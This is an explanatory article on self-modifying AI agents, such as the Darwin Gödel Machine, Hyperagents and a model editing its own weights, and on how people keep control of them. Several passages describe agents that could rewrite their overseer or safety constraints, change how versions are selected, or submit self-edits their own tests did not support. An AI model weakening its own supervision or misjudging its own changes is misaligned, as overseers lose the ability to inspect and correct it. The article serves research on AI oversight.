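# AI systems that write or choose their own programs, and how people keep control of them after deployment

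## Programs written or chosen by the system itself

Some AI systems do part of their own programming. When such a system is given a task that nobody wrote code for, it either writes a new program or runs the most suitable one it already has. Developers build systems this way because programmers' time is expensive and because the places where the machines work keep changing after the programmers have left. This makes it harder for the people responsible for a machine to answer for it, because the version it is running may not be the one that was examined and approved some months earlier.

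Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from examples, tests, a description in ordinary language or a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Selecting among stored programs is more limited, because every program exists before the system chooses. For example, a warehouse robot that carries boxes to a packing table may find new shelving across its usual aisle. It could select whichever of the five route scripts written by its maker's programmers gets through fastest, or it could synthesise a new script.

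If a robot can choose among five stored scripts, nobody has to visit the warehouse and change a setting each time the floor plan changes. But once the shelving blocks all five routes, a programmer has to write another script. A robot that writes its own script saves that work too, but it then runs a script nobody has read, whereas people could read and test the stored ones before the robot left the factory. Choosing among stored scripts can still surprise people. For example, at noon, with staff walking about, the robot may choose a script because it is the fastest, even though the maker tested it in an empty hall at night.

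### From proposal to use

However the program comes about, it goes through the same cycle. The system proposes a candidate, which is a program or program version that nobody has yet accepted for use. A scorer (the tests, benchmark or measurement) scores the candidate, and a selection rule determines from the scores which candidate to keep, develop further or install. For the robot, the scorer might be a simulator that times a hundred deliveries, and the rule might be to install any script that beats the incumbent, the version now in use, by five per cent. The winning script then replaces the incumbent. If the robot is already in a customer's building, the new script arrives through an update channel, the route by which new software reaches a system in use, including its keys, servers and installer. Running the script produces delivery times and faults, which the system uses to propose the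 next candidate. After enough rounds the robot has a lineage, the chain of versions from which the present one descends.

An experiment from November 2026 goes through most of this cycle on a small scale. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open language model access to its own weights, the 27 billion numbers, set by training, that determine its answers. With training switched off, the model could change its weights only by writing short programs. It could run itself up to 20 times on practice maths problems, with and without the edit, to compare the answers. The researchers' software then tested the edit once more, on problems that the model could not read, and the model either submitted the edit or withdrew it. If it submitted the edit, the edited model replaced the one in use.

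Over eight such sessions the model withdrew five times and submitted three times. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent on 490 held-out tasks, which played no part in producing or selecting the program under test. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion weights, worked under an earlier set of rules that lacked the researchers' extra check. It submitted an edit that its own tests did not support, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 47.5 per cent to zero. The scorer had worked, but the selection rule, which here came down to the model's own judgement, had failed.

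The study is a preprint that covers one family of models, mostly on mathematics. Its claim that the model "keeps getting better" needs some care, because each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, so each new version replaced the previous one instead of building on it.

### What changes, and when

An agent is an AI model that can take actions towards a goal, and most of what makes it an agent lies outside the model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents the agent at time $t$ as a pair, $\mathcal{A}_t = (\theta_t, \Sigma_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the model weights and $\Sigma_t$ is the scaffold, the ordinary code, prompts and tools around the model. The paper divides the scaffold into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. It counts a change as self-improvement only if the change lasts. For example, a delivery robot changes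 its configuration if it writes "avoid aisle 4" into its stored instructions, but not if it remembers that the aisle is blocked for only one delivery.

They put the lasting kind of change into a formula:

$$\mathcal{A}_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}\big(\mathcal{A}_{1:t},\ \mathcal{E}(\pi_{\theta_t,\Sigma_t};\ \Sigma_t,\ \mathcal{C}_t)\big)$$

The agent, following its current policy $\pi$, runs on a set of tasks $\mathcal{C}_t$. That run, $\mathcal{E}$, yields evidence such as results, critiques or proposed edits. The update rule $\mathcal{U}$ uses this evidence and the agent's earlier configurations $\mathcal{A}_{1:t}$ to commit a new configuration. Roughly, $\mathcal{E}$ covers proposing and scoring, and $\mathcal{U}$ covers selecting and installing. No term represents a person, so a human decision enters only if somebody builds one into $\mathcal{U}$.

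Self-modification is a change that a system makes to its own scaffold, tools, stored instructions or model weights. A robot that switches among five stored scripts does not modify itself in this sense, though its behaviour may change just as much. For any change, it helps to ask what it alters and when it takes effect, because the timing largely determines who can review it beforehand. The examples in the table are invented and all concern the warehouse robot.

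| What changes | Before release | Between releases | During use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among stored programs | The maker's test system compares five route scripts and sets the fastest as the default | A monthly comparison moves the default from script 2 to script 4 | The robot switches scripts when a pallet blocks the aisle |
| A tool | The agent writes a label reader, and the maker ships it | The agent rewrites the reader after a month of misread labels | The robot writes a converter for a new supplier's labels and keeps it |
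| The scaffold | The agent rewrites its planning code in the maker's laboratory | New planning code, written by the agent, goes out with the spring update | The robot adds a line to its stored instructions about the Monday rush |
| The model weights | The model trains on routes that it generated itself | The model trains on the season's delivery records | The weights shift a little after every delivery |

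The Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental agent that rewrites its own code, belongs in the scaffold row, and Fan and colleagues' model belongs in the bottom row. Neither was a product used by customers, so these two experiments provide the least evidence about the right-hand column.

Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the weights, which take more computation and affect everything the model does. This is a fair rule of thumb for training, but it fits less well when a model edits its weights directly. Each session behind the largest gains that Fan and colleagues report took a few hours on a single graphics processor. Scaffold changes can also be harmful even when they are easy to reverse, because the control logic in the survey's scheme includes safety constraints as well as routing and scheduling. An agent with permission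 to rewrite its whole scaffold may therefore rewrite its constraints too, unless its makers keep them somewhere else.

### Controllability

Controllability is the ability of authorised people to foresee what a system may do, inspect what it runs, stop it, restore an earlier version and correct it. With a given system, they may be able to do only some of these things.

People can foresee what a robot with five scripts might do by going through the list. If a robot writes its own scripts, they can only set limits on what any script may do and check that the limits hold. To inspect the robot, people must be able to find out which version is running and read it, but reading it may not tell them much. In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the best edit increased one timing parameter by 0.5 across all layers of a certain type. Anyone can read that edit in a few seconds, but only tests on hundreds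 of problems, all in mathematics, showed that it raised the score by 6.6 points.

Stopping a robot may not stop the program that writes its next script, because that program may run on a different machine from the one that moves the robot. A red button on the robot's back stops the wheels. If a server elsewhere keeps proposing and installing new scripts, the robot will restart with a different script from the one it was running when someone pressed the button.

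Restoring a system and correcting it are different remedies, though people often treat them as one. Restoring, or rollback, replaces the current version with an earlier one, which somebody must have kept. Correcting removes the fault from the current version. Fan and colleagues measured the difference in one case. They overwrote eight rows of one weight matrix with noise in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, after which the copy solved none of 200 held-out problems. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupt, found the matrix and capped the extreme values, and the copy then solved 33 per cent of the problems. The original model solved 58.5 per cent, so rollback would have been the better remedy if a clean copy was available. If every stored version already contains the fault, rollback cannot remove it, and the system has to be corrected.

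All five become harder as the lineage grows, so approval of version 1 is weak evidence about version 50. Approval rests on evidence about one program, and it applies to a later version only to the extent that every change in between preserved what the evidence showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each accepted update to the robot has an independent one in a hundred chance of spoiling something the scorer does not measure, such as the distance the robot keeps from people. After 49 updates, the probability that none has caused such a problem is $0.99^{49}$, or about 61 per cent. All 49 may still have met the test's requirements, because the test measured speed.

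The selection rule usually compares a candidate only with the current version, so nobody may ever have compared version 50 with version 1. Fan and colleagues avoided this problem because each model they submitted was one edit away from the original, and they compared it directly with the original. A system that builds each version on the last loses that direct comparison. Ren and colleagues add that some of the skills an agent acquires act on the agent itself, such as a routine for writing new tools. When the agent improves such a routine, it also changes how it produces later changes. Whoever approved version 1 and its method of producing updates may find that, by version 50, the system no longer uses the method they approved.

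Programs that people extend by hand can present the same difficulty. In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas, explaining why he doubted that anyone could build trustworthy software for the American missile-defence programme, complained of AI programs to which people added a rule whenever they met a case that the old rules did not cover. The usual result, he wrote, was a program "whose behavior is poorly understood and hard to predict". Automation makes the additions faster and leaves no programmer who might remember the reason for each one. Approval of version 1 remains useful for anything that later versions cannot change, such as a mechanical limit on the robot's speed.

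### Early history

Alan Turing (1947), in *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he was designing. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* chronology lists the talk as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence. Turing expected most jobs to use a mixture of stored and new programs, which he called instruction tables. To solve a differential equation, his staff would take most of the tables "off the shelf" and write a few for that job. He also planned for control by having the machine check, as it ran, that certain identities held. If a check failed, the machine would stop and show which one on a row of neon bulbs.

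Turing observed in his lecture that people had so far given computers only jobs whose user "fully understands what in principle is going on all the time". He asked whether that had to remain so, and imagined instruction tables that could modify themselves. After some time they might be "altered out of all recognition" but still do worthwhile calculations, perhaps even the intended ones by a much more efficient method. People would then have to admit that they had not foreseen the machine's progress. Fan and colleagues open their paper with his remark that letting a machine alter its own instructions provides the mechanism for learning from experience, but they omit the end of his sentence, "but this of course does not get us very far." Such a machine still needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones, and later in the lecture Turing asked that it have contact with human beings so that it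 could adapt to their standards.

EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, generated, modified and tested its own problem-solving rules. According to Ren and colleagues, its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. The user therefore did much of the scoring and selection.

In Somerset, David James and Scotty Bambury were preparing a commercial product called The Last One, based on the idea that people would never need to write another program after it. Tebbutt (1981) described it in *The Last One*, an article for readers of *Personal Computer World*. The user picked steps from menus to make a rough flowchart, and the system asked questions until it had filled the gaps. It then produced a BASIC program, typically 100 to 200 lines in five or six minutes. The system ran a small propose, score and select cycle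 on a home computer, writing one version of each program that followed the user's structure and another that it had optimised, running both, and saving the better one.

As the product developed, it also moved from selecting prewritten code towards writing its own. Tebbutt (1981) recounts in *Development of The Last One* that the early versions combined modules James had already written, and that only the seventh, in September 1980, generated its own code. The eighth automatically wrote new programs whenever the user changed the layout of a file. Tebbutt called the programs he saw "absolutely bug free", but he was an enthusiastic visitor watching a demonstration, and he acknowledged that a fault in the user's design could still make a program go wrong. By September 1981, the magazine *Practical Computing* was promising readers a look behind the hype.

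Parnas had heard such promises throughout his career. The oldest paper on automatic programming that he knew of dated from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape. Its "automatic" system punched the right holes when the programmer typed a short code such as CLA. Programmers now call that an assembler. Later, the term "automatic programming" covered translation from languages such as FORTRAN and ALGOL. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers had at the time. A specification that describes the steps is itself a program, and the flowcharts in The Last One can fairly be described that way.

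Language models now write usable code from a few lines of ordinary prose. Parnas expected specifications that leave out the steps to produce woefully inefficient programs, a judgement that has not held up well, at least outside the real-time military systems he had in mind. He also observed that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in algorithms. For example, if a warehouse manager forgets to specify that a robot must keep the fire exit clear, the system can write a script that meets the specification in full and has the robot stack boxes in front of the door.

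## How a system generates programs and rewrites its own code

People can describe the program they want with a specification, a few examples, a set of tests or a request in ordinary prose. All of these leave some details undecided, and the synthesis method determines those details.

For example, the warehouse robot carries at most two boxes at a time and needs a program that takes the number of boxes waiting, $n$, and returns the number of trips it must make to the packing table.

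### Four ways to generate a program

Deductive synthesis takes a specification and returns a program together with a proof that the program meets it. The specification here could be: return the smallest whole number $t$ for which $2t \geq n$. The synthesiser tries to prove that such a number exists for every $n$, and it builds the program out of the proof. For no boxes, $t=0$ will do, and for one box, $t=1$. For any larger $n$, suppose that $t$ is the fewest trips that clear $n-2$ boxes. One more trip takes the other two, so $t+1$ trips clear all $n$, and fewer would not. The separate cases of the proof become branches in the program, and the step from $n-2$ to $n$ becomes a call that the program makes to itself:

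$$\text{trips}(0)=0,\qquad \text{trips}(1)=1,\qquad \text{trips}(n)=\text{trips}(n-2)+1$$

The result is correct for any number of boxes, as long as the specification matches what people want. But somebody has to write that specification in formal logic, and the search for a proof becomes very slow as programs get larger.

Inductive synthesis takes pairs of inputs and outputs and returns a program that reproduces them. Suppose the warehouse manager gives three pairs: one box takes one trip, two boxes take one trip, and four boxes take two. A simple synthesiser tries every program in a small language, shortest first, until one fits. Let the language contain $n$, the numbers 1 and 2, addition, division rounded down, and an operation that returns the larger of two numbers. The shortest programs that fit have two operations, and there are several of them, including A and B below. Program C also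 fits if the language allows conditions.

| Boxes waiting | Trips the manager gave | A: $(n+1)\div 2$, rounded down | B: the larger of $n$ and 2, $\div\,2$, rounded down | C: 1 if $n \leq 2$, otherwise 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | none given | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | none given | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The programs fit the manager's three pairs equally well, but they differ on other inputs. With three boxes waiting, B sends the robot once and leaves a box behind. With seven, C leaves three behind. Synthesisers often break ties by preferring the shorter program, but A and B have the same number of operations, so that rule can't decide between them. A fourth pair (three boxes, two trips) would rule out B, and a fifth (seven boxes, four trips) would rule out C. Infinitely many programs would still fit, such as one that gives the same answers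 as A up to 100 boxes and returns zero after that. The synthesiser always has to choose by criteria that are not in the examples, so anyone who wants to predict what the program will do with new inputs has to know those criteria too.

Genetic programming takes starting programs, usually random ones, and a measure of fitness, and returns the fittest program found before time runs out. Fitter programs are more likely to become parents. Mutation replaces part of one parent with a new random part, and crossover replaces it with part of another parent. If fitness is the number of the manager's pairs that a program reproduces, the program $n \div 2$, rounded down, scores two out of three because it returns no trips for a single box, and the program $n+1$ scores zero. Crossover can put the second program where the first has $n$, which gives $(n+1)\div 2$, or program A. Mutation of the first program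 can put "the larger of $n$ and 2" in the same place, which gives program B. Both children have perfect fitness, but only A clears three boxes. A got its $n+1$ from a parent that got every pair wrong, which is a reason to keep weak programs for a while.

A language model takes a request in prose, often with existing code and tests, and returns the text of a program. It has learned from a large body of human code how programs usually continue, so it can write programs too long to find by searching through a list. Asked how many trips $n$ boxes need at two boxes a trip, it will probably write something like A, because programmers usually mean that by such a request. Assuming the usual meaning fills most gaps in a request sensibly, but it works badly when the building has an unusual rule that nobody thought to include. The model returns no proof that the program is correct, and the same request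 may produce a different program next time, so its developers rely on tests.

The self-modifying agents of the past two years combine these methods. A language model proposes each change, replacing the random mutation used in genetic programming, and benchmark tests measure the fitness of the result.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Programmers have long used code that alters its own instructions as an alternative to conditional branches, according to the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a coding agent, which reads, writes and runs code. The original Gödel machine is a theoretical system that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues considered such proofs impossible in practice and used benchmark results instead.

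The system started with one deliberately simple agent, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing whole files. It then ran for 80 iterations, each producing one new agent as follows.

1. The system picks a parent from the archive, its store of working agents. An agent's chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but it never reaches zero.
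2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, which show where it failed.
3. It proposes one new feature, and the system hands this proposal back to it as a task description.
4. The parent writes the feature into its own code. The changed code is the child.
5. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40 per cent of those 60 tasks and ranks among the archive's best two attempts another 140.
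6. The child enters the archive if its code runs and it can still edit a codebase, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, give the formula for a similar way of picking parents in a successor system. It first turns the score $\alpha_i$ of each agent into a weight,

$$s_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-\alpha_{\text{mid}})}}$$

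where $\alpha_{\text{mid}}$ is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and then adds a bonus for agents with few children. If the best three average 50 per cent, an agent at 50 per cent has a weight of 0.5 and an agent at 20 per cent has a weight of about 0.05. Before the bonus, then, the weak agent has roughly a tenth of the strong one's chance.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system separately on two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks taken from real bug reports for open-source Python software, and the agent has to change the software so that it passes certain tests. Polyglot covers several programming languages, and most of its tasks require a solution in a single file. The best agent raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 20.0 to 50.0 per cent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on 50 of the tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent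 on the full benchmark. The full benchmark gives the better estimate, because the system had used the 50 tasks to decide which agents to develop further.

The SWE-bench Verified figures come from subsets of the benchmark, and the 50 tasks in the second stage of testing come from only two projects. According to *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), which reuses these tasks, 25 come from Django, a framework for building websites, and 25 from Sphinx, a program that produces documentation. However, at least part of the improvement was general, because Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the finished agents also beat the starting agent in conditions that had played no part in the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 14.2 for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench,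 compared with 20.0 for the starting agent. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of 200 SWE-bench tasks and the developed agent solved 59.5 per cent.

The improvements were the kind a programmer might have added. The agents learned to view a file by line number and to replace a single passage instead of the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and having a language model choose the best one.

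Two comparison systems each lacked one component. In the first, the starting agent wrote every modification, so better coding agents were never used for the rewriting. This system improved at first but soon levelled off. The second kept no archive and always modified its latest working version, so a single bad change made all later progress harder. The full system beat both on both benchmarks. The archive helped because it kept agents that would have been discarded under a rule of keeping only improvements. The full system's best SWE-bench agent descended from two such agents, created at iterations 4 and 56, each of which scored worse than its parent.

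The agents could not change the language model, the upkeep of the archive or the way the system picked parents. They also could not change the procedure that produced the proposals in step 3, which the researchers had written by hand for coding. The system ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch, with time limits and restricted network access. The researchers monitored the changes and did not deploy the agents in real development work. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put its cost at around 22,000 dollars. The archive keeps every step of the lineage, so people can inspect a change or go back to an earlier version. This is an advantage over a system that overwrites itself, though somebody still has to read the changes.

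### What other systems can edit

Other researchers have since opened different parts of an agent to rewriting, and in one case had done so shortly before.

| System | What it can change | What people keep control of | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (May 2025) | Its own code, with its prompts, tools and workflow | The model, the tests, the archive, the choice of parents, the procedure for proposals | A sandbox |
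| Self-Improving Coding Agent (April 2025) | Its own code and prompts, including its built-in overseer | The model, the formula for the score, the rule that the best version does the next rewrite | Benchmark tasks, no real use |
| Live-SWE-agent (November 2025) | Tools that it writes during a task | The model, the agent's basic loop, limits on steps and spending | Benchmark tasks, no real use |
| Hyperagents (March 2026) | Its own code and the procedure that improves it | The model, the tasks, the tests, the choice of parents | A sandbox |
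| Weight editing by Fan and colleagues (November 2026) | Most of its model's weights | The practice problems, the limits on test runs, a few protected layers, the final evaluation | An isolated workspace |

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, gave their agent its whole Python codebase to edit. Instead of picking parents by chance, their system always let the best version so far write the next one. "Best" meant the highest value of

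$$U = 0.5\,p + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{c}{10}\right)\right) + 0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{t}{300}\right)\right)$$

where $p$ is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, $c$ the cost of a problem in dollars and $t$ the time in seconds. A run that reached the time limit lost half its value. Under this formula, an agent that gave up at once and spent nothing would get 0.5. So would an agent that solved every problem but spent ten dollars and very nearly 300 seconds on each. Nothing suggests that their agent took this way out, but the example shows how much of an agent's direction comes from a few weights that people choose.

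Over 15 iterations, at a cost of about 7,000 dollars, the agent's score on 50 randomly chosen SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17 per cent to a high of 53. The score fluctuated along the way, from 44 per cent at iteration 12 to 27 at iteration 13 and 53 at iteration 14. With 50 tasks, a score near the middle of the range has a standard error of about seven points from chance alone, so the highest of 16 scores probably overstates the agent's ability somewhat. Its final score of 51 per cent was still well above its starting point. The agent improved very little on mathematics and science questions. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that it often just passed these on to a reasoning model, o3-mini, and they suspect that some of the steps the agent had added to itself interrupted that model's reasoning.

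The most important part of the design for controllability was the overseer, a second language-model process that looked at the agent's activity every 30 seconds by default and could send it a warning or cancel its work. The agent could rewrite the overseer's code. Since every check took time and money, the agent could weaken its own supervision just by trying to make itself faster. Two of the benchmarks were also in the agent's codebase.

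Live-SWE-agent makes its changes while it works on a task, without any earlier search. Xia and colleagues began with an agent of about 100 lines that can only run shell commands. They told it that it could write its own tools, which are scripts that it saves and then runs, and after each step they asked it to consider whether a new tool would help. For a task involving MARC files, which store bibliographic records, the agent wrote a program that displayed them in readable form. In another case it wrote an editing tool that warns when the text to be replaced is missing, because the standard command reports success even if it has changed nothing.

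The tools raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 70.6 to 75.4 per cent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and by three to four points with each of three other models. The average cost per task rose from 56 to 68 cents with Claude and hardly changed with the others. The tasks come from real software projects, but the agent worked on them as a benchmark, and its fixes did not go to anyone who needed them.

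The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) lists this result, without ranking the methods, in the same table as the two 2025 systems that rewrote their own code and rose to 50 and 53 per cent. Those two systems worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and were scored on subsets of the benchmark. With the later Claude model, the plain 100-line agent solved 70.6 per cent before it had written any tools. Much of the gap between 50 and 75 per cent therefore probably comes from the language model, which none of these systems could change.

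An agent that writes tools during a task changes less of itself than one that rewrites its own code, but people have less time to intervene. People can read a new version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in its archive before anyone uses it, whereas a tool written at step 40 of a task is in use by step 41. Xia and colleagues limit the agent to 250 steps and three dollars per task, which caps its effort but does not restrict what its tools may do. If users delete the tools afterwards, the change does not last, so it is not self-improvement as Ren and colleagues define it. If they keep the tools, the agent starts its next task with tools that have not been tested separately.

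### Rewriting the method of improvement

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on the fact that an agent that gets better at repairing software also gets better at repairing itself, because it is software. Practice at judging research papers does not give an agent this skill. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues therefore combined two agents in one program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the job, and the meta agent rewrites the program, including its own code. The meta agent's first instruction was little more than "Modify any part of the codebase", followed by the location of the code.

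The reported result for each method is the median of five runs. The search ran for 80 iterations on coding and 100 on the other two jobs, which the agents learned together.

| Job | Starting agent | Hyperagents | Darwin Gödel Machine | The same, adapted to the job by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (full Polyglot benchmark) | 0.084 | 0.267 | 0.307, from a start of 0.142 | not needed |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 | 0.0 | 0.590 |
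| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 | 0.0 | 0.348 |

In paper review, the agent reads a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference and predicts whether the conference accepted it. The first agent scored zero because it failed to give its answers in the required format, so measuring from that score exaggerates the progress. A fairer comparison is a reviewing agent that other researchers had built by hand, which scored 0.630. The median of 0.710 is higher, but its confidence interval (0.590 to 0.750) includes the hand-built agent's score.

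In robot reward design, the agent writes a reward function, a formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The agents practised by writing rewards for walking forwards. In the final test, they had to write a reward for getting the robot's body as high as possible, for which jumping works better than standing up straight. The hyperagents nearly always wrote rewards that made the robot jump, while the version researchers had adapted by hand often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall. The difference between their scores was not statistically significant in either job, so the results support only the claim that the hyperagents did about as well without manual adaptation.

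Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the method of improvement had itself improved, using a task the agents had never practised, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They held the meta agent fixed and let it produce new task agents for 50 iterations. The original meta agent achieved a median gain of zero, while one that had developed on paper review and robotics tasks achieved 0.630. When they carried over only the developed meta agent and started from the original task agent, the gain was 0.620. With only the developed task agent, it was 0.100. The improvement therefore came mainly from the meta agent, the part that rewrites the program. It had, for example, written itself a record of scores across versions and a memory for its conclusions. In one note it recorded that a version had become too harsh a reviewer, and in a later note that the correction had gone too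 far, with 94 per cent of papers accepted.

Such notes can help a human reviewer understand why the program changed, but approval of the original meta agent does not cover later rewritten versions. In a longer follow-up on the grading job, the head start from the developed meta agent had mostly disappeared after 200 iterations. Systems that began with the developed hyperagents scored 0.640 and systems that began from scratch scored 0.610, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers do not claim to have shown that self-improvement can compound without limit.

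In the main experiments, the hyperagents could not change the tests or how parents were chosen. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say this restriction made the experiments safer and more stable, but they also call it a limitation. They report preliminary trials in which agents did modify how parents were chosen. The code ran in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time and memory. The researchers logged every change and published the logs. They warn that such systems could come to change faster than people can audit them.

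### Editing the weights

All of these agents left the language model as it was. The model with 27 billion weights that Fan and colleagues studied worked on the weights directly, and its method was closer to fault-finding than to random mutation. Its practice results showed that nearly all the answers it finished were right but that many ran out of their allotted length first. In one early session it compared its hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text, between finished and unfinished answers. The average difference gave it a direction $u$. It then changed two weight matrices in one layer by

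$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W$$

which weakens by 5 per cent whatever the matrix contributes along that direction. Accuracy on the 490 held-out problems went from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, a small gain that only just passed the researchers' test of significance.

The model submitted three edits in the eight later sessions. The best reached 63.8 per cent, a gain of 6.6 points. The others gained 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the smallest gain could easily be chance. The other five sessions ended in withdrawal. In three of them, the model had found no edit worth keeping. In the other two, it had an edit ready but withdrew it after the researchers' software tested it on 256 reserved problems and measured a gain of only 0.2 points.

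The versions with 4 and 9 billion weights mostly added random noise to themselves. The 9-billion version's edit left it unable to solve anything. It had tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, where no edit could lower its score.

Even the best edit, which raised accuracy by 6.6 points overall, made some results worse. Across 490 problems with eight answers each, 439 answers were right only with the edit and 182 were right only without it. If all 182 losses had been in one kind of problem that mattered to someone, the average would not have shown it.

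The researchers kept the model in an isolated workspace and barred it from editing the layers that read in text and those that turn the final hidden state into words. They left the decision to submit with the model. However, they recommend that every such model be evaluated "for safety as well as for the task" and then confirmed by a person before anyone uses it. Their own evaluation covered accuracy and whether answers finished. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, reported no independent replication as of 26 November. It also describes a forerunner from earlier that month, in which GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 per cent of the weights of a far smaller model and raised that model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. Because Astra was editing a separate model, the edit could not impair the system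 that had to judge it.

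## How candidate programs are scored and selected

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the algorithm selection problem, which covers any choice among finished programs that do the same job. Take a task $x$, features $f(x)$ that somebody can measure before the task starts, a set of programs $A$, and a measure $p(a,x)$ of how well program $a$ does on the task. The problem is to find a rule $S$ that uses only the features and picks the program with the best expected performance:

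$$S(f(x)) = \arg\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,p(a,x)\mid f(x)\,\big]$$

Suppose a warehouse robot has two route scripts. Script 1 takes 40 seconds in an empty hall and 95 in a crowded one, while script 2 takes 55 seconds in either. If the hall is empty 60 per cent of the time and crowded otherwise, script 1 averages 62 seconds, so a maker who had to set one default would choose script 2. If the robot can count the people in the hall, it can use script 1 when the hall is empty and script 2 when it is crowded, which lowers the average to 46 seconds.

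A robot without a camera cannot tell the two situations apart, so it loses this advantage. The performance measure matters even more, because the rule ignores everything $p$ leaves out, such as the robot's distance from people.

### Choosing among variants while the software runs

Software in use can learn these expected values from its own measurements. The developers of Dana, a programming language designed for this purpose, built a web server from small interchangeable parts. Some parts cached recent answers and some compressed answers, with several versions of the caches and compression methods. All variants of a part did the same job and had to pass the same tests. They could be combined into 42 different web servers.

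A control program ran different combinations on live requests and timed them. It chose among them using a multi-armed bandit, a method that mostly uses the option that has performed best so far but occasionally tries the others. It also estimated the speed of untried combinations from the parts they shared with tried ones, so it did not have to test all 42. Given the same requests, it settled on different combinations on data-centre machines and on the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

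To change combination, the control program replaces parts in memory while the server is running, sometimes tens of times within a second. Testing each combination separately does not cover the change itself, during which the server can reach a state that neither combination could reach alone. Dana's rules make it hard to write code in which this can happen. In mainstream languages, programmers have to prevent it by following strict conventions.

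People can list and test all 42 servers in advance, but the list can change. Engineers can add parts to the running system, and Dana's developers have also recorded short sequences of function calls, replayed them offline and used them to automatically generate faster variants, which then join the pool. The people who approved the original 42 have not examined these variants. To learn, the system also has to try inferior options on real work. For a web server that means a few slow pages, but a robot in a crowded hall could end up trying out a script among people.

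### Which version should have descendants

Rice's problem becomes harder when the selected program writes its own successors, because a low-scoring version may still write good ones. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, the best version so far always writes the next, so weaker versions never become parents. Zhang and colleagues tried the same rule in the Darwin Gödel Machine in place of their archive, which keeps weaker versions as possible parents. The best agent then reached 39.7 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and 30.0 per cent on Polyglot, compared with 50.0 and 38.0 per cent with the archive. They report no repeated runs of the best-score rule. However, three Polyglot runs with the archive averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably does not explain the whole gap.

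The system gives each agent in the archive a weight of $s/(1+n)$, where $n$ is the number of its working children and $s$ is the same score weight as in Hyperagents, but with the midpoint fixed at 50 per cent. An agent that scores 50 per cent and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that scores 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the lower-scoring agent.

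Although this spreads the attempts around, an agent's own score is still the main evidence of what its descendants will achieve. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested how good that evidence is. For each agent in a finished search, it compared the number the selection rule had used with the best score any of the agent's descendants reached. The correlations for the two older rules were between 0.27 and 0.44, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. Many agents with high scores had disappointing descendants, and some with modest scores started the best lineages.

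Their own rule judges an agent by its clade, the biologists' word for an ancestor together with all its descendants. It pools every test result in the clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{\text{tests passed by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tests taken by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

CMP stands for clade metaproductivity. Suppose agent X passes 12 of 20 tests and its two children pass 5 and 6 of 20, while agent Y passes 8 and its children pass 13 and 14. X's own score is higher, at 60 per cent to Y's 40, but Y's clade, here Y and its children together, passes 58 per cent of its tests to 38 per cent for X's, so Y is more likely to write the next version. The choice is partly random, but becomes less so as the budget runs out.

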